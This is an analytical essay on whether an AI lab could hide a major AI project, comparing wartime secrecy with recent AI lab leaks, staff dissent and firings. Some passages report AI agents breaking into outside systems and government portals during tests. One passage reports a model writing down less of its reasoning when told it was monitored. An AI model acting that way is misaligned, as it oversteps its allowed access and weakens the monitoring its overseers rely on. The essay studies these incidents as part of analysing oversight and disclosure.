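Loyalty can spread through a group as well, and make everyone quieter at the same time. The great wartime secrets depended on this.

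### The Manhattan Project

By some estimates, more than 600,000 people worked on the American atomic bomb between 1942 and 1945. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Spotlight*, only project officials and top scientists knew the project's purpose. Bill Wilcox, who worked at the Oak Ridge plant in Tennessee, asked at his job interview what he would be doing and was told only that it was secret.

These people talked a great deal. According to the project's official history, as described in the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*, classified information reached unauthorized people in over 1,500 cases. Most were careless talk. In 1943 several clergymen in the South preached about the devastating energy in tiny quantities of uranium-235, and investigators traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

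If all 600,000 workers had stayed for two years, which few did, 1,500 cases would be about 0.00125 per person per year, some 300 times Grimes's lowest estimate. The figure is crude because some of the cases began outside the workforce, but it suggests that people talk far more often than he assumed. The bomb still stayed hidden from the public because siloing left most workers with only fragments of information to give away, which made their talk mostly harmless.

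Some leaks revealed a lot. In March 1944 the *Cleveland Press* ran a story headlined "Forbidden City" by John Raper, a columnist who had been on holiday in New Mexico. It named Los Alamos, put its population at 5,000 to 6,000, identified J. Robert Oppenheimer as the man in charge and mentioned reports of huge explosions. It also repeated local guesses about the site's purpose, including chemical weapons and a beam that would stop aircraft engines. *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks* (Wellerstein, 2013) describes how General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, stopped the story from spreading and considered having Raper drafted to the Pacific until he learned that Raper was in his sixties. Germany and Japan seem to have done nothing with the article, which Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, attributes partly to luck.

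Congressional leaders hid the Manhattan Project's funding in larger spending bills, and the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, persuaded Senator Harry Truman to drop an inquiry into its costs, according to the National Constitution Center. Only seven or eight members of Congress knew about the project, according to an interview in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, but one of them apparently told a reporter about the hidden money. The Speaker of the House, Sam Rayburn, took the reporter aside and appealed to his patriotism. In a War Department memo, Patterson (1945) warned of "growing restlessness and impatience" among members, who could see the project's size and cost but could learn nothing officially about its nature.

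The Soviet Union learned far more than Congress did. OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (1995), a US Energy Department history, dates the first Soviet report of British and American talk about a bomb to September 1941, almost a year before the army set up the project. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, later gave Moscow detailed information on weapon design. Theodore Hall, another physicist there, confirmed and added to it, and David Greenglass, an army machinist, used family members to pass on what he knew. None of the three knew that the others were spying. In the summer of 1944 a stranger left a package of secret documents at the Soviet consulate in New York, and Soviet intelligence never identified him.

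Most of these people volunteered out of sympathy for communism, not for money. They decided separately, much as the formula assumes, though a shared ideology made each of them more likely to volunteer. OSTI estimates that espionage brought the Soviet bomb forward by at least 12 to 18 months. The first Soviet device, tested in 1949, was virtually identical in design to the one the Americans tested in 1945.

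The people guarding a secret may not know they have lost it. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a page of the official history praises the skill and ingenuity of the agents who worked on espionage cases. But Fuchs went on spying after the war and did not confess until January 1950.

A secret project can be discovered without an informant. Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist, noticed that British and American publications on nuclear fission had suddenly dropped off. He inferred that his foreign colleagues had started secret work on a weapon, and wrote to Stalin in April 1942 to warn him. This kind of inference works only when researchers who used to publish stop. Frontier labs already withhold most of their methods, so an observer today would learn less from missing papers than from other changes in the labs' behavior.

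### Bletchley Park and the stealth fighter

Bletchley Park, where Britain broke German ciphers during the Second World War, better supports the view that a large group can keep a secret. About 9,000 people worked there and at its outstations at the peak in early 1945. The wider public learned what they had done only in 1974, when F. W. Winterbotham, a former intelligence officer, published *The Ultra Secret*. Gustave Bertrand, a French officer, had told part of the story in a book the year before. The first volume of the British official history of wartime intelligence did not appear until 1979.

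Applying Grimes's method to 9,000 people over the 29 years from 1945 to 1974 gives a p of about 0.0000027, lower than in any of his three cases. Wartime patriotism can't explain all of this silence, because the war had ended. Staff had signed the Official Secrets Act, most had seen only a small part of the work, and many still considered their promise binding for life.

Bletchley also had a spy, John Cairncross, who worked there in 1942 and 1943 and passed decrypted German messages to Moscow. Soviet intelligence therefore knew during the war that Britain was reading German messages, about three decades before the British public found out. OSTI also names Cairncross as the likely source of the first Soviet report about the atomic bomb.

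The F-117, the first American stealth fighter, shows how a secret can come out in part. Lockheed first flew a small demonstrator in 1977 and the F-117 in 1981, and the Air Force had a squadron ready for combat by 1983. Thousands of people built, flew and maintained the aircraft. The Pentagon did not admit that the aircraft existed until November 1988, when it released a single blurred photograph.

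Journalists and hobbyists had worked out years before the announcement that the aircraft existed, but they had its name and shape wrong. After press reports in August 1980, the defence secretary, Harold Brown, confirmed that the United States had developed stealth technology. In 1986 a toy company sold a popular model kit of the supposed "F-19", and a crash in California that July led to more stories about a secret fighter. The model was smooth and rounded, while the real aircraft had flat panels and sharp edges.

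All three projects kept something important from the public for longer than an AI lab would need. The Manhattan Project and Bletchley Park did so while a hostile or potentially hostile state was reading their secrets. These precedents support Kokotajlo's view of how long a lab could keep the public unaware, and his prediction that China would find out. They give less support to the expectation that a leaker would warn the public.

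They are also famous, successful cases. A fair sample would include secret projects that leaked in their first month, which people now remember as ordinary news, and projects that nobody has heard of.

### The reply from the base rate

Because there are few cases to study, one alternative is to look at everyone who holds government secrets. *Snowdenizing UFAI*, a LessWrong post written after Snowden's disclosures, proposed that AI researchers pledge to expose unsafe projects. (UFAI stands for "unfriendly AI".) In the discussion, a sceptic estimated that about 5 million Americans had high security clearances, and guessed that 10 to 20 of them had leaked for ethical reasons in two decades. He concluded that project leaders need not worry much.

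Fifteen leaks from 5 million people over 20 years imply a yearly leak probability, p, of 0.00000015 per person, less than a twentieth of Grimes's lowest figure. Among a thousand equally discreet insiders, the chance of a leak within six months would be less than one in 10,000.

The numbers are rough, and the sceptic took the 5 million from the top result of a web search. A more serious weakness is that most people with a clearance never come across anything they would feel bound to expose, so their silence is little evidence of what someone who does would do. The comparison should count only people who have seen something they think is gravely wrong, and nobody knows how many there are. The count also leaves out spies, careless talkers and officials who brief reporters to win an argument, and a lab's secret could get out in any of these ways.

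The post is less concerned with actual leaks than with the fear of them. After Snowden, according to the post, intelligence agencies required two people to open sensitive files together, which slows everyone down. If the best researchers were known to oppose unsafe projects, a secret project would have to distrust its own staff or do without those researchers. Another commenter objected that the government would hire people who hadn't signed the pledge, leaving the project with fewer staff who cared about safety. The leak rate p therefore depends partly on whom the employer chooses. A lab that picks 50 people for their discretion will have a lower p than one that tells everyone who works on the model.

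### How a lab differs

The official history of the Manhattan Project, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, attributes its workers' discretion largely to "patriotism, loyalty to the fighting men" and the wish to surprise the enemy. A frontier lab in peacetime can't count on those motives. Some of its employees may believe they are in a race with China, but others joined because they feared what AI could do, and a hidden AGI project might be exactly what they feared.

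Labs also don't put their staff through government clearance, which includes background investigations and questions about foreign contacts. Groves's security officers could remind a careless worker of the Espionage Act, but a company mostly relies on confidentiality agreements, dismissal and lawsuits. Stealing trade secrets is a crime in the United States, but a researcher who tells a reporter that a powerful model exists, without handing over files, runs much less risk than Snowden did.

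The press is also harder to keep quiet than it was in the 1940s, when American newspapers followed a voluntary censorship code and Rayburn could talk a reporter out of a story in a corridor. Today several news organisations have reporters who cover the AI labs full time, know the staff and can receive encrypted messages at any hour. They compete to publish first. A lab could ask them to hold a story, but it couldn't give a war as the reason.

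These differences all suggest a higher p at a lab than in a wartime project or an intelligence agency. But employees with valuable shares may be reluctant to damage the company, which would lower p. A p of 0.003 would mean about three leaks a year at a company with a thousand insiders, which doesn't seem high for a firm that reporters cover every day. Most leaks from such a firm, however, concern products, pay and quarrels. The rate for a closely held secret that staff believed to be dangerous could be lower, because the lab had chosen who knew, or higher, because those people had a reason to speak.

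### Measuring the leak rate

Measuring how often the labs' secrets leak would settle much of this. Researchers would need a list of past secrets, such as training runs, unreleased models and planned launches. For each one, they would record how many people knew, for how long, and whether anything got out before the lab announced it. The list would have to include secrets that didn't leak, so only the labs, or an auditor with access to their records, could compile it.

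A few cases would be enough to test the higher figure. Ten secrets that 500 people each kept for six months add up to 2,500 person-years. If p were 0.003, about seven or eight leaks should have occurred. If none had, a standard statistical rule would put p below about 0.0012 with 95% confidence. That limit would still allow a 45% chance that at least one of a thousand insiders would leak within half a year. Lowering the limit to a 5% chance would take about 30,000 person-years without a leak, more than the labs could collect from a handful of projects.

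The records should also list what came out and who learned it. They should separate calm periods from crises, because keeping every secret about its products doesn't show that a lab could keep one that frightened its own staff.

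## What has leaked from AI labs, and what stayed inside

Complete records from the labs aren't available, so the best evidence of how well they keep secrets is what has reached the public since 2023. The table lists the clearest leaks. One of them exposed a decision to hold back a model, which isn't one of the four secrets, but a rival can learn a good deal from it.

| When the public learned | What came out | How it got out | Timing |
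|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | The weights of Llama, a Meta language model | Someone posted the file online | About a week after Meta began sharing it with researchers |
| November 2023 | The existence of Q*, an OpenAI research project, and some idea of its ability | Insiders talked to reporters | Perhaps five months after the first results |
| January 2024 | The weights of an older model from Mistral, a French lab | A customer's employee posted them | Unknown |
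| 26 March 2026 | The existence and strength of Anthropic's Claude Mythos | Anthropic left draft files open to the public | 30 days after staff began using it |
| 1 September 2026 | Part of the design of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Disputed | Two days before release |
| 28 September 2026 | OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra | The Wall Street Journal reported it | Before the planned release |
| 24 November 2026 | Staff fears about much stronger models at Anthropic and OpenAI | More than two dozen sources talked to Axios | Unknown |

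### A draft announcement and a rumoured breakthrough

Claude Mythos leaked through Anthropic's publishing system, without an insider having to disclose it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, reported that the system made uploaded files public unless a user changed the setting. Close to 3,000 unpublished files were publicly accessible, including a draft blog post about the model. Two outside security researchers found the material separately, and Anthropic closed off the search function after Fortune asked about the exposed files.

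In the draft, Anthropic called Mythos "by far the most powerful AI model we've ever developed" and said it was far ahead of any other model in cyber capabilities. A spokesperson then confirmed that the company was testing a new model. After a leak, reporters rarely have both the developer's own written estimate of a model's strength and an official confirmation.

But Anthropic wasn't trying to hide Mythos for long. It had already given the model to some early-access customers, and the exposed files also included plans for a retreat at an English country house where European chief executives would try unreleased Claude capabilities. A lab that meant to hide a model wouldn't write a launch announcement, so this particular accident would be less likely. But the lab would still produce test results and internal guides, and a badly configured server could expose them even if every employee were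 discreet.

News of OpenAI's Q* project reached Reuters through two sources, according to RNZ's *OpenAI's latest breakthrough a threat to humanity, board heard* (2023). In November 2023, just after OpenAI's board had sacked and then reinstated the chief executive, Sam Altman, Reuters reported that several researchers had written to the board about a discovery they thought could threaten humanity. After Reuters contacted the company, OpenAI acknowledged the project in an internal email, Fortune (2023) reported. The system could reportedly pass basic mathematical tests.

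The letter's existence is much less certain than the project's. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers reportedly warned internally about breakthrough AI discovery* reports that Reuters had not seen the letter, and that a source told The Verge the board never received one. Outsiders therefore had good evidence that Q* existed but weak evidence of what it could do, and they couldn't check the frightening story about it.

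OpenAI's chief scientist has since described a breakthrough that may be connected to Q*. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) recalls that in mid-2023 a project called RLSlow produced the first results that convinced him OpenAI could scale up reasoning models, which work through a problem in written steps before they answer. He and a colleague spent that night at the office, wondering how to alert people to the results. He doesn't mention Q* in this passage, so the connection is a guess. If the two were the same line of research, the public heard a rumour about five months after the breakthrough, got a product after more than a year, and could read a first-hand account after three years.

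### What two dozen sources gave away

The Axios article had far more sources than the Q* story, but it disclosed less about the models than one would expect from so many sources. Outsiders already knew that Anthropic and OpenAI had stronger unreleased systems.

Mills added mostly information about people and plans. Employees feared that executives would put profits before safety, and several thought their leaders had lost touch with how serious the risks were. Some suggested that if the companies kept their most capable models internal, outsiders could still benefit through products for business, science and mathematics. This information is valuable to the public and to regulators, but a competitor would learn very little from it about how to build the models.

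The companies' replies confirmed some of this. OpenAI's spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". The spokesperson also said the company had delayed pretraining for a recent model to allow for more security, which shows that a reporter's questions about one secret can lead a company to disclose another.

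The two dozen sources included people outside the two companies, so not all of them were employees breaking a confidence. Their number still shows how far knowledge of the internal debates had spread. A lab would struggle to hide the existence of a disagreement that so many people will discuss with a reporter.

Product decisions may be especially hard to keep secret. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the news got out before its planned release date. A lab that cancels a launch has to tell the engineers, sales staff and partners who were preparing for it, which it wouldn't have to do for a project that was never meant for release.

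### Part of Astra's design

OpenAI had already disclosed the existence of the first GPT-6 Astra model when its design leaked. Fiegerman (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses work on new Astra model to boost safeguards* that on 7 August 2026 the company announced it couldn't rule out that the unreleased model would be able to find and exploit unknown software flaws without human help. OpenAI had therefore disclosed one of the model's most dangerous potential abilities, but not how the model worked.

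On 1 September, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* described a technique that improved the model's performance but made less of its thinking visible. The article's keywords include "recurrent depth" and "latent reasoning". A model with recurrent depth runs its intermediate results through the same layers several times before producing the next piece of text. Latent reasoning takes place in the model's internal numbers rather than in words. Both let a model do more computation without writing more text for people to read.

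Pachocki called the report "confused". He gave no specifics and didn't deny that the model used greater depth, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana* (2026). In the safety document published with the model, OpenAI acknowledged a substantial drop in how well people could monitor its written reasoning. In one test, the model wrote down less of its reasoning when testers told it they were monitoring it. These findings fit the leaked account but don't prove it, because a model's reasoning can become harder to read for other reasons.

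OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*), two days after the public got a partial account of its method. That gap is a poor measure of how long the method stayed secret, because OpenAI must have chosen the design well before it trained the model.

Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that people at several AI companies had already spent the summer discussing more opaque models that could reason for longer while writing less down. A researcher at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, drafted a proposal that companies avoid such designs, and an OpenAI employee posted it in a company Slack channel with two dozen members. The Information's story linked an idea that specialists were debating to a particular product. OpenAI opened a leak inquiry and later fired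 three safety researchers, who deny sharing any secrets.

An incomplete account of a method can also mislead people. Mowshowitz (2026), in a commentary also titled *An Alien Mind*, writes that the leak briefly made the situation look even more alarming than it was. He adds that Pachocki hurried to correct misunderstandings that might set off a race towards models nobody can monitor. Whether or not the story was accurate, competitors who believed it had a reason to try the technique.

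Anthropic also treats model design as the kind of secret most likely to leak. When it agreed to let METR's staff work inside the company almost as employees, it told its own employees that they could share information with METR's staff, but not model architectures, because of the high risk of leaks.

### Weights that got out

The two confirmed leaks of model weights began outside the labs. In February 2023, Meta offered Llama to researchers who applied for access, and about a week later someone posted the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. In January 2024, a Mistral model appeared online. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that it was a compressed copy of an older model, leaked by an employee of an early-access customer.

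Both companies had already given the file to outsiders, which a lab hiding AGI would presumably avoid. These cases show how easily a file spreads once someone posts it, but they are weak evidence of how secure weights are inside a lab. The leakers also wanted to share what they had. If a foreign intelligence service or a rival stole weights for its own use, the theft might never become public.

### How long a model stays inside

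Kokotajlo guessed that labs typically take three to nine months to disclose a frontier capability. Claude Mythos Preview offers an unusually good test of this guess because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model's published safety document, gives the date an early version became available for internal use, 24 February 2026.

Fortune revealed Mythos Preview 30 days after Anthropic began using it internally. Anthropic published the system card on 7 April, 42 days after internal use began and less than half of Kokotajlo's lower figure, but offered the model only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) dates the first general release of a model in the same class, Fable 5, to 9 June, 105 days after internal use of Mythos Preview began. The public therefore waited about six weeks for Anthropic to describe the model and about three and a half months to try a comparable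 one.

A small group at Anthropic also knew the model was special before its first internal use on 24 February, though the document doesn't show how long before. According to Anthropic, there were early signs during training that the model would be very capable, and staff were worried enough to arrange a 24-hour safety review before they let colleagues use it widely.

Even the six weeks may not be typical. The leak could have hastened the announcement, although Anthropic had already drafted one. Mythos was also good at finding flaws in widely used software, and Anthropic wanted the organisations that maintain that software to use the model before attackers had anything similar, which meant telling them about it. A lab would have no comparable reason to tell anyone about a system whose main strength was AI research.

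Other models have taken longer to be released. According to Stix and colleagues, GPT-4 spent six months inside OpenAI before its release. Anthropic's Model 2 was still unreleased three to four months after its training ended. For Astra, we can measure only the 27 days between OpenAI's warning about the model's cyber abilities and the start of its release. That interval begins with a public statement, so it leaves out all the time the model was secret.

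These cases are too few to give a meaningful average. They are consistent with the lower half of Kokotajlo's range if the lag is measured up to release, but Mythos shows that a lab can announce a frontier model much sooner. No lab in these cases tried as hard as it could to keep a model hidden.

### When the lab doesn't know either

The delay between an event and its disclosure can include time when the lab itself didn't know about the event. If a company learns in August about an event that took place in April and announces it the same month, it hasn't kept a secret. For three incidents, the delay can be divided at least roughly into the time before the lab knew and the time after.

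| Event | Time before the lab knew | Time the lab knew before outsiders did |
|---|---|---|
| A hacker gets into OpenAI's internal forum, early 2023 | A few months at most | About 15 months |
| A setting switches off safety filters for Anthropic's contractors | 11 months | Up to four and a half months |
| An OpenAI agent gets into an Australian Medicare portal, 18 June 2026 | Six to eleven weeks | 10 to 40 days, until OpenAI told the government |

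The forum intrusion is the best example of a lab keeping something quiet. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that the hacker took details of OpenAI's technology from employees' discussions but didn't reach the systems where the company builds its models. Executives told the staff at a meeting in April 2023 but decided not to tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners and they believed he was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

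A secret known to a whole company thus lasted more than a year. If 400 people knew for 15 months, that is 500 person-years. At the illustrative rate of three leaks per thousand insiders a year, the expected number of leaks is 1.5, and one reached the press. This match is weaker evidence for the rate than it looks, because we know of the case only because somebody eventually talked. But the case does show that a secret can last a long time even if insiders leak at that fairly high rate.

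Anthropic took longer to notice one of its safety failures than to disclose it. Darth Sahara's report for the Russian technology site iXBT, *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), describes how a setting meant only for internal use switched off both the blocking of dangerous content and the logging of conversations. About 50,000 contractors sent 133 million messages without these checks before the company noticed in April 2026. Because logging was off, Anthropic lacked the records it would normally use to find such a problem.

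In another case, the company had the records but hadn't found the events in them. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into outside organisations during tests that went back to April. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and identified four cybersecurity evaluations in which models had reached the open internet, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The same outside partner had built all four. Up to four months passed between the break-ins and their disclosure, but not all of that delay can be treated as concealment.

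Google confirmed in September, after press reports, that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test in May. Outsiders would need to know when Google found out to tell how much of the roughly four-month delay was secrecy.

Labs also disclose different amounts to different audiences. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further incidents, including some in which Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites when it should not have. Some took place on American government sites. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified the agencies, but has withheld the organisations' names from the public, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing flaws in their systems. The government therefore learned of these incidents before the public did.

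None of these incidents was a hidden breakthrough. A lab has legal and commercial reasons to delay disclosing embarrassing news, whereas it often wants to advertise a strong model. But an incident can affect outsiders' systems, and they may notice, so a lab can't always choose when the incident becomes public.

### What an outsider can do with a leak

Most of the leaks revealed that something existed and roughly how strong it was. Anthropic's draft blog post reported "dramatically higher scores" than the previous model's in coding, reasoning and cybersecurity. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model* (2026) also mentions an OpenAI model, code-named Spud, that had finished pretraining. Altman had reportedly told staff that it could "really accelerate the economy". An outsider could tell from that remark that he was enthusiastic about Spud, but not what the model could do.

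Leaks about the same model can also conflict, as they did with Claude 3.5 Opus. The Algorithmic Bridge's *This Rumor About GPT-5 Changes Everything* describes how the story kept changing over six weeks in late 2024. On 28 October, a Reddit user claimed that Anthropic had scrapped the model. On 11 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company still planned to have one. Bloomberg published a discouraging report on 13 November, and SemiAnalysis published a favourable one on 11 December.

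The same article proposes that OpenAI had built GPT-5 and was keeping it for internal use. Its author calls this pure speculation and says no leak or insider rumour supports it. Theories like this make it harder for readers to recognise a genuine anonymous leak.

How much a competitor gains from a leak depends on what made the model better. Sometimes the obvious approach works and the only uncertainty is whether it is worth the money, so news of success gives a rival most of what it needs. In the Mythos draft, Anthropic described a model larger than its Opus models and expensive to run. A rival could infer that building a bigger model had paid off, which was useful to know after the disappointing reports about Claude 3.5 Opus. But if an advance depends on a clever technique, the same news only gives competitors a reason to start looking for it.

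The Astra leak went further by pointing to a type of technique. A few sentences from an insider could narrow the search for a team trying to copy it, but the team would still have to run experiments to work out how many times to repeat the layers, how to keep training stable and what data to use.

### The secrets missing from the record

Like the three scandals Grimes studied, everything in the opening table became public, so the table can't show how often secrets hold.

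Recent cases also make the lags look shorter than they are. Suppose a lab builds ten models in January, discloses five after two months and the other five after a year. Someone who compiles a list in July will find only the first five and conclude that the average lag is two months, when the average for all ten is seven. Similarly, a model that a lab finished in August 2026 can appear in a list made in November only if the lab disclosed it within three months.

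The list also reflects uneven press coverage. Most of its entries concern OpenAI and Anthropic, which many reporters cover, and reporters may have asked fewer questions about secrets at less closely watched labs. The list also leaves out information that went only to a competitor or a foreign intelligence service.

Counting authorised briefings as leaks, by contrast, would make a lab seem worse at keeping secrets than it is. An executive can let a reporter hear about a powerful unreleased model to impress investors. When sources are anonymous, readers usually can't tell whether the company wanted the story out. Anthropic attributed the Mythos exposure to human error, which is believable because the same store held many unrelated files.

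### Publishing the dates afterwards

Labs would also correct much of this if they published the records needed to measure the leak rate, perhaps a year after the fact, when the commercial harm would be smaller. The records would include the date staff first used each model and the date the lab found out about each incident.

The starting date needs a strict definition, because a lab could make its lag look shorter by counting from a model's final version when staff had already used earlier ones. It would be better to use the date when any internal version first passed a particular test, such as completing a research task that normally takes an expert a week, and to have an auditor check that date against the lab's logs.

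If the records showed that news of the strongest models usually got out within six weeks, even when the lab was trying to keep them quiet, Kokotajlo's prediction would require a lab to become much better at secrecy just as it had more to hide. If they showed instead that hundreds of employees had used several such models for half a year without outsiders finding out, a lab could hide AGI for that long with the precautions it already takes.

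## What disagreement among staff does to a secret

Some leaks from AI labs come from carelessness, but others start with an employee who thinks the company is doing something dangerous. Many employees at frontier labs could come to think so, because the labs recruit from a field in which many researchers believe that AGI could transform the world or end human life. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes a post in which Mikita Balesni, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, put the chance that AI kills all humans above 10%. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on making AI systems do what people intend, gives a similar figure for the next decade alone.

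People who share this fear disagree about how fast to go, which safeguards matter most and who should decide. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that joining the race to superintelligence was a gamble that "should not be launched from a private company's Slack". An employee who agreed with him would have a reason to expose a hidden AGI project even if it broke no law and passed its safety tests.

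The same fear can also keep people quiet. By Coxon's account, his colleagues at Anthropic understood the danger but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. Someone who believes that will want to hide the project from less careful rivals. *Snowdenizing UFAI*, the LessWrong post about a whistleblowers' pledge, makes a similar exception, treating it as good to expose unsafe projects and bad to expose safer ones. Two colleagues on the same project could disagree about which kind it is.

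### A pledge to expose unsafe projects

People who took the pledge would promise to fight unsafe AGI development through internal channels, with outside allies, or by telling the public. The post's author expected the fear of leaks to slow secret projects, because leaders would know that many researchers had taken the pledge but not which of them would keep it.

This depends on the researchers being hard to replace. The author assumed that only a handful of people would be good enough to make progress on AGI.

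The main objection in the comments is that a secret project could recruit people who hadn't signed the pledge, or who were willing to break it for national security, and so end up with fewer cautious staff. Another commenter pointed out that an employer worried about leaks should welcome the pledge, because it would provide a list of people to avoid.

The author replied that the norm didn't need a list of signatures, as long as everyone knew that researchers in the field tended to think this way. Excluding the cautious ones would also slow the project. But the author conceded that this advantage would fade as computers improved and less exceptional scientists became able to do the work. AI workers that replace researchers would have the same effect.

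The more people hold this view, the more a lab loses by excluding them. In July 2026, employees of several AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development. Jasmine Wang, a signer who then worked at OpenAI, guessed that the signers made up 8–10% of all frontier lab staff. That share gives a rough idea of how common strong concern is, though signing such a letter is far from promising to leak. A lab that excluded every signer would still have about nine-tenths of its staff to choose from, and could easily fill a project of 50 people. But it would have to choose them deliberately, because 50 people picked at random would include four or five signers on average, with only about a 1% chance of including none.

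A commenter who lacked the skills to work on AGI suggested a different pledge, in which people like him would promise to support anyone who suffered a great personal loss for exposing the risks. This avoids the hiring problem, because an employer can't tell from a list of donors which of its researchers might talk.

### Maven and Dragonfly

Two disputes at Google in 2018 show how staff react when they discover a project they object to. In September 2017, Google began work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Staff outside the project started discussing it on internal mailing lists early the next year, and Gizmodo made Google's role public on 6 March 2018, about six months after the work began. Google never said how many employees knew about the project during that time.

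About 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract, and about a dozen resigned. The protest led Google to tell staff in June 2018 that it wouldn't renew the contract when it expired. That month Google also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in 2025.

Dragonfly, Google's censored search engine for China, stayed hidden for longer. Work began in spring 2017, and The Intercept revealed it about 16 months later, on 1 August 2018. The Intercept reported that only a few hundred of Google's 88,000 employees knew about the project. Managers told some of them that they could lose their jobs if they discussed it with colleagues, and limited the involvement of the company's privacy and security reviewers. One source told The Intercept that the leaders' greatest fear was that internal opposition would slow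 the work. That fear is close to what the pledge's author hoped for, but Google's leaders responded to it by telling fewer people.

After the story about Google's Dragonfly project came out, about 1,400 employees signed a letter demanding more say over such projects. Jack Poulson, a research scientist, was among a handful who resigned. Google later told the Senate that it had ended the project.

Most of the Dragonfly protesters had learned of the project from the press. Google had siloed it, so they couldn't object until someone inside the circle leaked it. If 300 people knew for 16 months, that is 400 person-years, which gives slightly more than one expected leak at the illustrative rate of three per thousand insiders a year. Like the intrusion into OpenAI's forum, Dragonfly is publicly known only because someone talked, so it can't confirm the rate. But Google did keep Dragonfly secret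 for longer than the three to nine months Kokotajlo had in mind, even though many of its own staff would have hated the project.

### The three researchers OpenAI fired

In October 2026, OpenAI fired Balesni, Wang and Tomek Korbak after an inquiry into the leak about GPT-6 Astra's design. All three were safety researchers who had openly criticised the direction of the company or the industry.

Before joining OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a 2025 paper on why developers should preserve the written reasoning that lets people monitor a model. In August 2026, Balesni and some colleagues drafted a proposal for companies to agree not to build models that hide this reasoning. He told the Wall Street Journal, in a report carried by Hindustan Times, that he had discussed the proposal with a board member and a senior executive. After OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Ryan Greenblatt, then at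 the nonprofit Redwood Research, he also shared a version without company secrets with Greenblatt.

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. METR had contracted Greenblatt to help read the logs, and Korbak communicated with him through OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI staff disagreed about how much METR should see. Korbak worried that it would get too little access, while Mia Glaese, a vice-president, wanted to keep it from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property.

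In September, OpenAI's security team called the three into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see Signal chats with him. They found that some of the researchers had set their messages to disappear. About a week later, OpenAI called the three to separate meetings at the same time and dismissed them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date as 1 October.

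The three researchers give different accounts of why OpenAI fired them. Balesni says OpenAI told him that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. Korbak says it objected to how he had communicated with METR, but *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) quotes him as saying that "talking to METR was my job". Wang says OpenAI fired her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She had once needed that access for her work, and had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove it. She says she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once.

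OpenAI says it fired the three safety researchers for breaking clear rules on sensitive information, not for their views on safety. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said the breach went beyond what the three had described in their public letter. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the company told NPR each had violated policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator. A spokeswoman said OpenAI hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the firings.

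The three fired safety researchers deny ever sharing confidential information outside OpenAI, and Greenblatt denies giving any to The Information. In their letter, they said they had dealt with outsiders in coordination with board members and senior executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

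Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI has described the misconduct only in general terms and says it usually keeps employment matters private. That policy is normal, but it leaves outsiders nothing to check. The three researchers have an obvious interest in defending their reputations. According to thezvi, most people outside OpenAI who discussed the case believed them, partly because of the company's record.

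OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and another researcher in 2024 over alleged leaks, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner says he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He says he had also written a memo about security and refused to sign a staff letter demanding that the board resign. In *OpenAI #8*, thezvi warns that this account is only one side of the story.

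Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes Wang's worry that staff will be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". Both accounts come from people OpenAI dismissed, and nobody has surveyed the staff who remain. A main fear of the three dismissed researchers was that OpenAI would use the firings as a pretext to pull back from outside auditors, but it was still working with METR and Redwood in late October.

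The pledge's author expected suspicion to burden a dangerous project with extra rules. At OpenAI, much of that burden seems to have fallen on the people checking for danger, because their work requires them to know sensitive details and talk to outsiders. A lab that wanted to hide AGI could remove its most likely whistleblowers this way, but it could also lose some of its best safety researchers and still not know who had leaked.

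### Most dissenters don't leak

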